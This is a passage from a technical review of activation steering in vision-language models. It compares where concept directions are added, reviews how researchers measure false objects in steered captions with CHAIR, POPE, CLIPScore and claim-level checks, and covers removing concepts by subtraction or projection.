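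Several simpler explanations fit the same results. A caption of a rich scene has more places to mention another object. In one example, steering toward "fish" on a picture of fruit on a table with a glass of water produced a caption with what appeared to be a fish in the glass. A caption such as "a plain white image" has no comparable place. A natural scene is also more likely to contain something that the judge would accept as related to the concept. The directions may also fit the activations of natural pictures better than those of a blank one, because they came from pairs of natural pictures. The large boost on white images adds little evidence, because the word's logit may have started very low and the logits of competing words may have risen too.

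To test the hypothesis, one could start every answer with the same words, such as "The image contains a", and compare the probability of the object's name across the three backgrounds. If white images still suppressed the name, the reason could not be that the sentence had no place for it.

Steering can work even when the image is blank. Ferrando and colleagues got detailed descriptions from white images by adding features inside the visual encoder, and Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues got reports of absent objects from a gray image by steering the image tokens. These results show that the effect of a blank image depends on where the concept is added. They don't refute visual verification, because an addition at either place could supply the evidence that the model checks.

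### Image tokens and answer positions

Steering the image tokens changes the image information that later positions receive, while steering the answer positions changes how the model generates text. The two methods work best in different layers.

Steering the image tokens is useful only up to a certain depth in the model. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues showed Gemma-3-27B a uniform gray image, added visual directions for 150 concepts one at a time, and asked the model to name the main object. The table gives some of the settings they tried, with one setting at the answer positions for comparison.

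| Where they added the direction | Relative strength | Model reported the concept as seen |
|---|---|---|
| Visual encoder, layer 26 | 1.0 | 43% |
| Image tokens, layer 0 (connector output) | 0.4 | 0% |
| Image tokens, layer 5 | 0.4 | 62% |
| Image tokens, layer 21 | 0.2 | 47% |
| Answer positions, layer 37 (text direction) | 0.2 | 23% |

Steering with visual directions at the image tokens worked from layer 5 to layer 21 but not at layers 0, 29 or 37. The rows can't be used to rank positions because they also differ in steering strength and sometimes in the kind of direction.

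The upper limit makes sense if later positions no longer draw information from the image tokens after that layer. To check this, the researchers used a task in which a real photograph normally stops the model from reporting an added concept as a thought. They replaced the photograph's image tokens with those of the gray image from a chosen layer onward. Starting the replacement by layer 15 removed the photograph's influence, but starting it at layer 25 did not. Past that point, adding a pizza vector at the image tokens changes activations that the answer positions hardly use.

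The reason for the lower limit is less clear. At the connector output, the model may not yet represent objects in a form that a single added vector can reproduce, or the steering may have been too weak, since the tests there only went up to a strength of 0.4.

An early window for the image tokens is consistent with the finding by Khayatan and colleagues that steering LLaVA works better in deeper layers. They added their vectors at all positions and used the last layer for their main results. No later layer can read the image tokens after that, so changing them there can't affect the answer, and only the change at the position that predicts the next word affects that word.

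One experiment compared the effects of steering different sets of token positions to change answers from "white" to "black". Steering every position had the largest effect, followed by steering all the text. Steering only the generated tokens did little, but also steering the last token of the prompt made a considerable difference. The model predicts the first word of its answer from that last prompt token, so if steering starts one position later, a one-word answer is already fixed. In a full caption, steering could still influence the later words, but not the first.

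At the answer positions, strength also changes how the model reports the concept. With text directions at layer 37 of Gemma-3-27B and a gray image, Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues found that the model reported seeing the concept in 0% of trials at α = 0.1, 23% at 0.2 and 51% at 0.4. In captions of real photographs, doubling the strength from 0.2 to 0.4 also led to many more mentions of the absent object. But steering more positions, by starting about 60 tokens earlier at the question, reduced reports of seeing the concept at α = 0.2 from 23% to 6%.

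Adding the same steering vector at every answer position also affects words that have little to do with the concept. *Steer Where It Matters* (2026), a paper on steering to reduce hallucination, argues that only some tokens in an answer depend strongly on the image, so a constant vector may disturb many that need no correction. In "Two zebras graze beside a dirt road", the vector acts on "beside" and "a" as well as on the nouns. Steering the image tokens instead avoids this direct disturbance, but it changes the image information used for the whole caption.

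The window from layer 5 to layer 21 was found only in Gemma, and other models may read images differently. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in LLaVA models, where blocking attention to an object's image tokens hurts performance in early to middle layers and hardly matters later. In *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, however, Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3-VL-4B on two images with the same question and copied activations from one run into the other, one layer at a time. When the task was to name an object, copying the activations at the image tokens still shifted the answer toward the image they came from, even in late layers. Steering an object at the image tokens might therefore work in much later layers of Qwen3-VL-4B than of Gemma.

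Blocking and copying test different things. Blocking a route that the model normally uses may do little harm if the model can get the same information by another route. Salazar and colleagues found such backup routes, so they relied mainly on copying.

They also found that the route depends on the kind of information the model must output. For spatial relations, such as whether one object is left of another, the information moved from the image tokens to the question's tokens in the middle layers, and copying the image tokens after that had no effect. Steering the image tokens in a later layer might therefore change which object a caption names but not where the caption places it. Giving the model a list of possible answers also changed the route, with more of the information about the object's identity passing through the question's tokens. A researcher who finds a good layer with a multiple-choice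 question should therefore test it again with an open request for a caption.

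## How is the accuracy of a caption measured?

A test of steering counts a caption as a success if it names the target concept as present, even when the concept is absent from the image and the caption is therefore false. If none of the test images contain a pizza, a method that puts pizza into 80% of the captions makes at least 80% of them false, and a more successful method would make more of them false.

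The same reasoning gives a lower bound on the share of captions with false mentions when only some of the images contain the concept. If a share q of the images contain it and a share S of the captions say it is present, at most q of the captions can say so correctly, so at least S − q mention it falsely. With S = 80% and q = 30%, at least half the captions falsely mention the concept. Accuracy therefore needs a separate measure that compares the caption with the image or with a record of what the image contains.

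### What steering scores measure

In *Sparse CLIP*, Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) tested whether steering could make a VLM misname the main subject of a photograph. They trained the VLM on a visual encoder with sparse features and showed it 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, each labeled with its main subject. For each photograph, they turned off the features most associated with the true label, turned up those of another label chosen at random, and asked the model to name the main subject in a short answer. They scored the steering by how far the answer moved away from the true label and toward the random one, so a model with a perfect score would misname the subject of almost every photograph. The test suits its purpose of demonstrating control, but it can't measure accuracy. They also flagged abnormally long answers as a sign of corruption, but a short, fluent and wrong answer would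 pass that check.

To measure the movement, they used Sentence-BERT:

similarity = cos(e(t), e(c))

Here t is the model's text, c is the name of the concept, and e turns each into a vector. The formula doesn't include the image, so "A pizza on a table" gets the same score whether the photograph shows a pizzeria or a zebra. Similarity to the concept can therefore show that a text moved toward it, but not whether the text is true.

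The GPT-4o judge that Deng and colleagues used never received the image either. Its instructions also counted steering as a success if the unsteered text already contained the concept and the steered text kept or emphasised it, so a caption that steering left unchanged could count as a success.

Deng and colleagues also report a score called "faithfulness", which is about the vector and not the caption:

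ρ = (logit change from adding the vector) / (logit change from the real object)

The score is a ratio of two changes in the logit of the concept's name. The numerator is the change when the researchers add the vector while the model processes images that don't contain the object. The denominator is the change between those images and partner images that do contain it. A score near 1 means the vector raises the logit about as much as the object itself would. For physical objects, the six models scored between 0.88 and 0.98. A vector with a high score is well suited to producing a false caption, since the images it is tested on don't contain the object.

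### Counting false objects

A popular measure of false mentions is CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), which comes from *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* by Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018). It has two versions:

CHAIR per object = false object mentions / all object mentions

CHAIR per caption = captions with at least one false object / all captions

Lower values are better. To compute them, a program splits each caption into words, makes plurals singular, and uses a list of synonyms to match the words to object categories, so that "player" counts as "person". A special rule for two-word names prevents "hot dog" from counting as a dog. The program then checks each object against a list of what the image contains.

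Rohrbach and colleagues built that list from both the object labels in COCO and the captions people wrote for the same photographs, because neither source is complete. COCO labels dining tables but not coffee tables, which people also call "tables", and people writing captions leave out many of the objects they see. When the researchers used only one source, CHAIR counted more true mentions as false.

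Suppose an image contains a zebra, a tree and grass, and a model writes four captions for it at different steering strengths. Object recall, in the last column, is the share of the objects in the image that the caption names.

| Caption | Objects named | False objects | Object recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebras near a tree | zebra, tree | none | 2/3 |
| Zebras beside a pizza | zebra, pizza | pizza | 1/3 |
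| A pizza on a table | pizza, table | pizza, table | 0 |
| A photograph | none | none | 0 |

Three of the six object mentions are false, so CHAIR per object is 3/6. Two of the four captions contain a false object, so CHAIR per caption is 2/4. The caption "A photograph" contains no false objects because it names no objects, but its recall is zero. A steering method could therefore lower CHAIR by making the model write less. Rohrbach and colleagues recognised this gap and called for further measures that account for missed objects.

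The omission rate is the fraction of true objects in the unsteered caption that the steered caption leaves out. It differs from recall, which measures how much of the image a caption covers. If steering changes "Zebras near a tree" to "Zebras beside a pizza", the caption loses one of its two true objects, so the omission rate is 1/2. The grass in the image doesn't count as an omission, because the unsteered caption never mentioned it.

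CHAIR has an advantage over counting only mentions of the steered concept because it also detects side effects. For example, steering a model toward "pizza" may also make it mention a table that isn't in the image.

But CHAIR can only count the objects in a caption that belong to a predefined set of categories, as *Plausible May Not Be Faithful* (2022) points out. Rohrbach and colleagues used the 80 object categories of COCO, which don't include trees or grass. In the example, real CHAIR would therefore find five object mentions instead of six, and the score per object would be 3/5. Recall would be 1 for both captions that name the zebra, so it would no longer reflect the loss of the tree.

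CHAIR checks only for objects in COCO's categories, but a researcher may steer toward a concept outside them. Only 36 of the 150 concepts that Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues used match COCO categories. If steering added a volcano or a saxophone to every caption, the CHAIR score would not change.

Word matching causes other errors too. The procedure has no step for negation, so "There is no pizza here" would count as a false mention of pizza. It also ignores attributes such as color, so the VLM that described a red rose as blue would get a perfect CHAIR score for that caption.

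### Longer captions, more errors

CHAIR scores from different experiments are hard to compare because they depend on the length of the captions. Suppose that each object mention has a 5% chance of being false, independently of the others. A caption with n mentions then contains at least one false object with probability

1 − 0.95ⁿ

This is about 10% for two mentions and 64% for twenty, although the model is equally reliable in both cases.

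Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, found a large effect of this kind. They asked five VLMs either to "generate a short caption" or to "provide a brief description" of COCO images. MiniGPT-4's descriptions were nearly five times as long as its captions, and the share that named an object not in the image rose from 9.5% to 31.5%. For LLaVA, the share rose from 32.7% to 62.7%. InstructBLIP wrote very short texts for both prompts and stayed below 4%.

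LLaVA's longer descriptions also contained more false objects in proportion to the objects they named. Its CHAIR per object rose from 10.5% to 18.8%, so the number of mentions doesn't fully explain the increase in errors. In 2018, Rohrbach and colleagues found no obvious link between length and false mentions, but the captions they studied averaged only about nine words.

False mentions in a caption also depend on one another. Rohrbach and colleagues ran a captioning model twice, the second time preventing it from naming any COCO object that was absent from the image. After the unrestricted model named a false object, the words that followed differed between the two runs 47.3% of the time. In some captions one false object led to another, such as a cat and then a chair, neither of which was in the image. A caption may therefore name three false objects even though the model was pushed toward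 only one of them.

Researchers still use CHAIR, but now on much longer captions. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) requests a detailed description of up to 512 tokens, while Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues asked for one sentence and stopped the model after 40 tokens. Even an unsteered model would probably have a higher CHAIR score per caption with the longer limit, so a fair comparison must at least report the lengths of the steered and unsteered captions alongside their scores.

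### Asking yes/no questions

Li and colleagues responded to these problems with POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), which replaces the caption with questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" Half of the questions concern objects that are present. The other half concern absent objects, which the researchers choose in one of three ways:

- Random: any absent object.
- Popular: the absent objects that are most common in the whole dataset.
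- Adversarial: the absent objects that most often appear together with those in the image.

Adversarial questions are the hardest, because a model that relies on which objects usually appear together tends to answer yes. InstructBLIP's accuracy was 89% on random questions, 81% on popular ones and 74% on adversarial ones.

POPE reports accuracy along with precision, the share of "yes" answers that are correct, and recall, the share of present objects for which the model says yes. The F1 score combines the last two:

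F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A model that always says yes has a precision of 1/2 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 66.7%. This score is misleadingly high because the model may not have used the image at all. In 2023, MultiModal-GPT answered yes to every popular and adversarial question, and LLaVA answered yes at least 95% of the time in every setting. Reports of F1 therefore need to include the share of "yes" answers.

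A model's tendency to answer yes weakens one argument for POPE, which is that its scores are stable. Li and colleagues report that LLaVA's F1 varied only between 66.7% and 68.7% over four wordings of the question, while its CHAIR per object varied between 10.5% and 18.8% over four wordings of the caption request. But these F1 scores are all close to that of a model that always answers yes, and a model that gives nearly the same answer to every question will look stable under almost any wording.

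POPE is still in use. *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025) describes a version with 500 images from each of three datasets and six questions per image for each of the three ways of choosing absent objects, which makes 27,000 questions in total. *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026) uses POPE and a second set of 9,000 questions about 20 kinds of object. Three-quarters of the questions in the second set are about absent objects, so a model that always answered no would be 75% accurate on it.

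A standard set of POPE questions also rarely tests the steered concept. Under random sampling, the questions for each image cover three absent objects out of about 76 candidates, so an image without pizza has only about a 4% chance of getting a question about pizza. Under popular sampling, such a question may never appear. Anyone who uses POPE on a steered model therefore has to add questions about the steered concept.

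A larger problem is that steering can make a model's yes/no answers disagree with its captions. Li and colleagues found that the two agreed in unsteered models. InstructBLIP answered no for 1,303 objects, and its captions included none of them. MiniGPT-4 answered no for 1,445, and its captions included five. It answered yes for 961 of the 1,034 objects that its captions did include. But Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues found that steering changed captions far more than yes/no answers, so a good POPE score doesn't guarantee that a steered model's captions are accurate.

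Like CHAIR, the original POPE covers only whether objects exist. *H-POPE* (2024) is a hierarchical version that draws on a dataset of attribute annotations, so its questions could also cover an object's attributes, such as whether a rose is blue.

### Comparing captions with other captions or with the image

Older measures such as CIDEr compare a caption with human-written ones and give credit for every matching word, so a false caption can score well if enough of it matches. In one case from Rohrbach and colleagues, a model described a woman on a cell phone and added a bench that wasn't there. This caption scored 0.87 on CIDEr, while a caption that mentioned only the woman and the phone scored 0.54.

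Optimising for such a measure can make captions less accurate. When researchers trained a captioning model called TopDown to maximise CIDEr, its score rose from 107.6 to 117.2, but the share of captions that mentioned an object that wasn't in the image also rose, from 8.4% to 13.6%. *Negative Object Presence Evaluation (NOPE) to Measure Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2023) cites several papers that found the same weakness in CIDEr and two similar measures, METEOR and SPICE. The drop in CIDEr that Khayatan and colleagues saw at high steering strengths therefore doesn't show how many captions had become false.

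CLIPScore needs no human captions, because it compares the caption directly with the image in CLIP's shared vector space. *A Conformal Risk Control Framework for Granular Word Assessment and Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) gives the formula as

CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cos(c, v), 0)

where c is the vector of the caption and v is the vector of the image. The original paper, *CLIPScore* (2021), reported a higher correlation with human judgements than existing measures such as CIDEr and SPICE, though it was weaker on news captions, which require knowledge beyond the image. A variant, RefCLIPScore, also uses human captions when they are available. According to *Evaluation of Multilingual Image Captioning* (2025), it takes the harmonic mean of CLIPScore and the caption's similarity to the closest human caption.

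CLIPScore depends on the image, unlike similarity to the steered concept, so it should usually fall when a zebra caption turns into a pizza caption. But it combines truth and detail in a single number. Suppose that "Zebras near a tree" has a cosine of 0.30 with the image, "Zebras near a tree with a pizza" has 0.27 and "An animal outdoors" has 0.22 (these values are invented). Their CLIPScores are then 0.75, 0.68 and 0.55. The caption that wrongly mentions a pizza scores higher than the vague but true one, and the score doesn't show which word is wrong.

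CLIPScore has two further limits that are specific to current VLMs. The text encoder of the original CLIP accepts at most 77 tokens, so a false mention near the end of a 512-token description may have no effect on the score. Also, if CLIP confuses two objects, a VLM that uses CLIP as its image encoder, such as LLaVA, may name the wrong one, and CLIPScore may then give the caption a high score.

### Checking claim by claim

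A more detailed approach is to split the caption into small claims and check each of them against the image:

claim accuracy = true claims / all claims

The earlier example of a wrong attribute, "Two green zebras graze beside a dirt road," contains seven claims: there are zebras, there are two, they are green, they are grazing, there is a road, it is a dirt road, and the zebras are beside it. Only the colour is wrong, so the claim accuracy is 6/7, or 86%, and CHAIR counts no errors.

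The score depends on how one splits the caption. If "two green zebras" is a single claim, the same caption has five claims, four of them true, and scores 80%. One mistake can also count several times. A model that mentions a pizza that isn't in the image and then describes its olives, crust and plate loses points for each detail. Splitting the steered and unsteered captions by the same rules helps with the first problem, and counting false objects separately helps with the second.

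Claim accuracy doesn't penalize omissions, so the caption "A photograph" would get full marks. To measure coverage, one lists the facts that a good description should contain and counts how many the caption states. Claims about mood are also hard to check, because two careful people may disagree about whether a road is lonely. For such words, a third verdict, such as "can't tell", is more honest than a forced choice.

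If a VLM checks the caption, it must run without steering. If its image tokens carry a steering vector for pizza, it could confirm a pizza that the same vector put into the caption. A different VLM is even safer, because an unsteered copy of the captioning model may repeat the errors that model makes without steering.

### Model judges and human labels

Any judge, human or model, makes mistakes, and they distort the measured effect of steering in a predictable way. Let T be the true share of correct claims, s the share of correct claims that the judge accepts, and f the share of false claims that it wrongly accepts. The measured accuracy is

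M = sT + f(1 − T)

If steering changes the true accuracy T by ΔT, the measured accuracy changes by (s − f)ΔT, where s and f are the fractions of correct and false claims that the judge accepts. Suppose steering lowers the true accuracy from 90% to 50%, and the judge accepts 95% of correct claims and 20% of false ones. The measured accuracy then falls from 87.5% to 57.5%, a drop of 30 points instead of 40. The formula assumes that s and f stay the same, but they may change because steering can produce falsehoods that are easier or harder to spot than the model's usual ones. For example, a false claim that there is a pizza on a savannah is easier to reject than a false claim that there is one on a restaurant table.

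Researchers can estimate such errors by comparing the judge with human labels. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues did this for their scoring of single-word answers. One author labelled 307 concept-answer pairs as the same, related or unrelated, without seeing the automatic scores. Synonyms, plurals and more specific terms counted as the same. The table gives each automatic method's agreement with these labels on which pairs were the same.

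| Scoring method | Pairs scored | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Exact word matching | 307 | 0.92 |
| Judge: Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 231 | 0.95 |
| Judge: gpt-oss-20b | 164 | 0.93 |
| Embedding matching with MiniLM | 307 | 0.65 |

Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. It is more informative here than plain agreement because the human judged only 83 of the 307 pairs to be the same. A method that rejected every pair would agree with the human on 73% of them but have a kappa of 0.

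Exact matching was almost never wrong when it found a match (a precision of 0.99), but it missed 11% of the true matches, such as "cacti" for "cactus". MiniLM, a small model that turns words into vectors, found 96% of the true matches, but 36% of the matches it reported were wrong because it accepted associations such as "loyalty" for "dog". The small difference between exact matching and the two judges doesn't show which is more accurate, since the judges scored only some of the pairs.

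The choice of method can change a result considerably. In one test, the researchers steered Gemma-3-27B toward a concept and asked it for the first word that came to mind. Exact matching found the concept in 3.3% of the answers, the Qwen judge in 5.3% and MiniLM in 15.3%.

This validation tested word matching, not whole captions. The human had to decide whether "cacti" means "cactus", which didn't require looking at an image. High agreement on this task doesn't show whether the same judge can find a false object in a long description, notice that the zebras are green, or recognise that "no pizza" isn't a claim that there is a pizza.

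Human ratings don't necessarily measure truth either. Rohrbach and colleagues asked crowd workers to score captions for 500 images from 1 to 5 by preference, with three people rating each image. CIDEr had a correlation of only 0.28 with these scores, and adding the per-caption CHAIR result raised it to 0.32. This suggests that CHAIR captures something people care about, but their preferences also reflect style and detail. Rohrbach and colleagues also cite a study in which visually impaired people differed in whether they valued coverage or correctness more, a difference that an average preference score would hide. To validate a judge of steered captions, people would need to check each claim against the image and mark it as true, false or impossible to tell, using a sample that includes both steered and ordinary captions.

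## Does adding a concept make captions name things that are not there?

It does, at least in Gemma-3-27B. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues tested this on 108 COCO photographs, three for each of 36 kinds of object. Each photograph had one clear subject that filled 25–70% of the frame. For each one, they chose a concept missing from its COCO annotations, added that concept's direction to the model's activations, and asked for a one-sentence caption of at most 40 tokens. The model always wrote the most probable next token, so each setting gave one caption per photograph.

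| Steering | Captions that named the absent concept |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Random direction | 0% |
| Direction of an unrelated concept | 0% |
| Answer positions, α = 0.2 | 5% |
| Answer positions, α = 0.4 | 42% |
| Image tokens at layer 21, visual direction, α = 0.2 | 87% |

A result of 0% in 108 captions is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, but chance can't explain a jump from none to about 94 captions. The errors also depend on which concept's vector is added. When it was the vector for an unrelated concept, 4% of captions named that concept and none named the original one.

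The random-direction control is weaker than it looks. A random direction is very unlikely to produce one particular concept, so we would expect a result of 0% even if random directions filled the captions with other false objects. Similarly, when the researchers added strong text directions, which act as noise, to the image tokens of a gray image, the model's output often mentioned a default object such as a cat, which a count of the added concept would miss.

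Steering at the image tokens seems to work better with real photographs than with the gray image, while steering at the answer positions seems to work worse. With the same visual direction at the image tokens, the model named the concept as the main object of the gray image in 47% of trials, compared with 87% for captions. With steering at the answer positions and α = 0.2, the rates were 23% for the gray image and 5% for captions. The two tasks differ, since the gray-image prompt asked for a single word and told the model about injected thoughts. Still, the pattern would make sense if a concept added to the image tokens becomes one more thing in the scene, which a sentence has room to mention, while a concept added during writing competes with the real objects for each word.

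The experiment that replaced a picture's image tokens with gray ones suggests that the real objects do compete with the added concept. When the replacement began at layer 25 or later, the model reported a concept added at the answer positions as visible in 69–77% of trials, compared with 23% when the image was gray from the start. The researchers suggest that the early layers establish that there is a picture of something and the added concept then supplies the content. They did not directly measure whether the early layers do this.

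### Why do yes/no answers change so little?

The researchers also asked the model, "Is there a [concept] in the image?" The model's answer was yes for 7% of the photographs without steering and for 12–19% with it. Steering with unrelated concepts or random directions had similar effects, so the extra yes answers probably come from disturbing the model's activations and not from the concept. The model could handle such questions, since its answer was yes for 96% of the photographs when the question named the object that was there.

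So a vector that puts pizza into most captions barely changes the model's answers about whether a pizza is present. The experiment doesn't show why, and the explanations below are conjectures.

At the answer positions, the difference may simply come from which words the added vector makes more likely. A pizza direction makes "pizza" more likely but need not favour "yes" over "no", and a one-word yes-or-no answer has no room for "pizza". This explanation is weaker for the image tokens, where the added vector should act as visual evidence.

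For the image tokens, the explanation could be that the vector is the same at all 256 positions, so no part of the picture looks more like a pizza than any other. If the model's answer to the question depends on a region that stands out, there is none to detect, while a caption based on the picture as a whole would still mention pizza. Adding the vector to only a small block of image tokens and repeating the question would test this.

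The test would need an image encoder that keeps information about each part of a picture in the tokens for that part. Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, looked at which image token most strongly activated the feature for an object. That token lay inside the object's bounding box in 93% of cases with the DINOv2 encoder but only 20% with CLIP, so steering a block of CLIP's tokens may not steer the matching part of the picture.

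Part of the gap may also come from the scoring. Steering can introduce the concept at any word of a caption, but it has only one chance to change the answer to a yes/no question. Because the model always picks the most probable token, steering could raise the probability of "yes" from 5% to 45% and the answer would still be "no". Recording the probabilities of "yes" and "no" would show whether steering had changed them.

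### How far does the 87% reach?

The count covers a single concept, and neither the main results nor the appendix reports whether the rest of the caption stayed accurate. The one-word task provides some indirect evidence for steering at the answer positions, since the model usually still named the object in the picture at α = 0.2. There is no comparable figure for steering at the image tokens, which had by far the larger effect on captions.

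The annotators may have missed some objects, but this matters little here. Without steering, the model answered that the object was present in 7% of the photographs. Even if it was right every time and the annotators had missed the object in all of those photographs, at least 80% of the captions would still contain a false mention.

The concepts were all concrete nouns such as "volcano" and "saxophone", so the experiment didn't test added actions, attributes or relations. The caption test also used only one model. In the gray-image task, the researchers steered the answer positions of six VLMs. LLaVA-1.5-7B claimed to see the concept in 49% of trials, Gemma-3-27B in 23%, and the other four in at most 2%. The researchers had chosen each model's layer and strength for a different task, getting the model to name the concept as an injected thought, so these figures don't show which models are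 easiest to mislead. Still, the variation is a good reason not to treat 87% as typical of VLMs. Gemma is not an exception, though, because Deng and colleagues got all six of their models to name added objects.

### Pencils in the image encoder

The pencil experiment in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* ended with a love poem entirely about pencils. This is impressive control, but the poem doesn't count as a false description of the image because it isn't meant to describe the image.

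Pach and colleagues repeated their one-word test on 1,000 random ImageNet photographs, this time with only ten features. This version is closer to captioning. They again scored each answer by its similarity to the images typical of the feature.

| Comparison | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Random image and class name | 0.185 |
| Answer without steering | 0.211 |
| Answer with steering | 0.263 |
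| Image and its correct class name | 0.283 |

Steering closed about 72% of the gap between the unsteered answers and correct class names. This would happen if about 72% of the answers became as good a match as a correct name and the rest stayed the same. That is a rough reading, because the similarities vary a lot between pairs.

A single word can't name both the photograph's subject and an unrelated added concept, so an answer that switched to the added concept was false unless the photograph also showed that concept. Pach and colleagues did not score accuracy, so the number of false answers is unknown. The test also covered only the first ten features of the dictionary, though it used a broad set of images.

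### A second pedestrian

Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) come closest to checking the rest of the description in *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*. They used a driving simulator to make sets of images that differ in only one respect, such as whether there are one or two pedestrians on the road. They then trained linear probes to tell the images apart in six VLMs with fewer than 4 billion parameters each, two of which are versions of the same model.

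The probes worked on standardised activations, in which each number has been divided by its standard deviation. To steer the raw activations, the researchers therefore had to convert the probe's weights w back:

s = (w/σ) / |w/σ|

Here σ holds the standard deviations, w/σ is computed element by element, and s is the resulting direction of length 1. To turn one object into two, they set w to the weights for "two" minus the weights for "one". They added the direction inside the language model while it answered "Describe this image briefly." For the examples of presence and count, they added it at the image tokens of the first layer.

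They used 50 images for each model and type of change, and tried five steering strengths on each image. A case counted as a success if at least one of the five descriptions switched to the target and otherwise stayed accurate. They left out cases where the original description did not mention the thing to be changed. The table adds up their counts for the six models.

| What changes | Successes | Lowest and highest model |
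|---|---|---|
| Presence of a pedestrian | 287 of 290 (99%) | 94–100% |
| Presence of a traffic barrel | 236 of 236 (100%) | 100% |
| One pedestrian becomes two | 201 of 274 (73%) | 8–98% |
| One traffic barrel becomes two | 149 of 245 (61%) | 0–71% |
| Which of a truck's blinkers is on | 188 of 208 (90%) | 77–100% |
| Side of the road a pedestrian is on | 277 of 289 (96%) | 88–100% |

The near-perfect results for presence probably come almost entirely from removals, because a case counted only if the original description mentioned the starting state, and a short description seldom says that there is no pedestrian. In the blinker and roadside results, the errors are wrong attributes. The models rarely mentioned the blinker or the side of the road unprompted, so the researchers used prompts that asked about them.

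Only the two count rows remain as evidence for added objects, and their results are the weakest in the table. The lowest rates come from one model, DriveFusionQA, which succeeded in 3 of 38 cases with pedestrians and none of 5 with barrels. It often gave a stock reply that the car is driving forward slowly. Without this model, the success rate for a second pedestrian rises to 84%.

All of these rates overstate how often a single fixed strength would work. If each strength worked in 20% of cases, independently of the others, at least one of the five would work in 67%. The five attempts on one image are not independent, so the inflation is probably smaller, but the published totals are not enough to calculate it.

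Theodoridis and colleagues conclude that the rest of the description stays accurate, but their own examples include other unintended changes. When they steered Qwen3-VL from one person to two, a man crossing the road became a man and a woman, although the steering direction represented only the number of people. In another model, one traffic barrel became a pair of traffic cones. In a third, removing a pedestrian also turned a stop sign into a yield sign. Their standard for "otherwise accurate" must therefore have been fairly lenient. Checking each claim separately would have caught all three changes.

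It is surprising that these probes worked, given how badly the plain probes of Savietto and colleagues steered. One possible reason is that Theodoridis and colleagues added a fixed amount, which they could choose from five options, instead of exchanging one direction for another. This is only a guess, because the models, images and scoring also differed.

### Do unsteered models go wrong in the same way?

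Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues suggest that ordinary hallucination may occur when a concept becomes active inside the model and the model reports it without distinguishing it from the evidence in the image. The captions from their steered models show that this can happen, but not that it happens without steering, which the researchers leave as an open question.

Errors made without steering tend to be plausible. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models by Self-Injecting Hallucinations* (2025) uses this to create artificial errors for training. Its method picks an absent object that often occurs with those already described, starts a sentence with a phrase such as "A chair appears", and has the VLM finish it without seeing the image. Steering can also make a model name implausible objects, such as the pizzas in the zebra photograph. The two kinds of error could still share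 a mechanism. In an unsteered model, a dining table might weakly activate the concept "chair", and steering would replace only this first step by activating the concept directly.

The strength of the steering is a bigger problem. At layer 21 of Gemma-3-27B, steering at a relative strength of 0.2 adds a vector about eleven times as long as a raw text-derived concept vector. These experiments don't establish that the concept of an absent object is ever that active without steering, or that a much weaker activation would be enough to put the object in a caption.

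An active concept doesn't always appear in the caption. *Vision-Language Asymmetry in Bistable Image Captioning* (2026) describes tests on drawings that can be seen as either a young or an old woman. For seven of eight drawings, SAE features for both readings were active in the CLIP encoder, yet the unsteered captions never said "young" or "old". The researchers then added the average direction of 15 features for one reading. No strength produced a caption that clearly described either reading, and stronger steering made the text less fluent. The vector was still reaching the language model, because the captions changed in other ways, such as mentioning an exaggerated eyelash and a feather-like hair accessory.

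Yes/no answers give another reason to doubt that steering reproduces ordinary hallucination. In tests by Li and colleagues, unsteered models mostly answered yes when asked about objects they had named in their captions. Steered Gemma mostly answered no about the objects it had named. If steering reproduced ordinary hallucination, one would expect Gemma's answers to match its captions too. However, the comparison is between different models, and the 2023 models had a strong tendency to answer yes.

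To test this directly, a researcher could take false mentions in unsteered captions, measure how far the image tokens extend along the visual direction of each falsely named object, and compare this with similar photographs that the model captioned correctly. Higher values before false mentions would support the proposed route, especially if subtracting the excess removed the false object from the caption and kept the real ones. If the values were the same, the error would more likely come from the language side of the model, for instance from the words it had already written.

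## What happens when a concept is removed or replaced?

Subtracting a visible object's direction from the model's activations makes the model less likely to name the object, so when the subtraction works, the caption omits it. Replacing one concept with another produces a false attribute or a false object, because the caption still describes something in the picture but gets its colour, shape or identity wrong.

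CHAIR detects false objects but not other caption errors, and omitting a real object can raise the score as if the model had hallucinated more. If a caption names three real objects and one false one, and steering removes a real one, CHAIR per object rises from 1/4 to 1/3 even though steering added no false object. Tests of removal therefore also need to measure recall or the omission rate.

Removing a concept can also introduce false claims. In driving-simulator tests by Theodoridis and colleagues, removing a pedestrian from a description also changed the stop sign in it to a yield sign.

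### Subtracting a fixed amount or the whole component

The simplest way to remove a concept is to reverse the sign of the steering formula:

h′ = h − αv

Subtracting αv changes every activation by the same amount. Suppose the pizza direction v has length 1, α is 2, and the activations for three photographs have components of 3, 2 and 0 along v. Subtraction leaves components of 1, 0 and −2. The first activation still has a positive pizza component, and the third, which had none, now has a negative component that may never have occurred in the model's training.

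A projection avoids this by subtracting exactly what is there:

h′ = h − (h·v)v

All three photographs now have a component of 0. Pach and colleagues' method does something similar with a sparse autoencoder, where setting a feature to zero removes exactly the amount that was active.

The model may retain the concept after any of these operations. Later layers might recover the pizza concept from the crust and melted cheese, if other directions represent those. The removal may also affect other objects. If a table direction u has length 1 and overlaps with the pizza direction v, projecting out the pizza changes the table component by −(h·v)(v·u). With a pizza component of 3 and an overlap of 0.3, the table component falls by 0.9, which could be enough to remove the table from the caption too.

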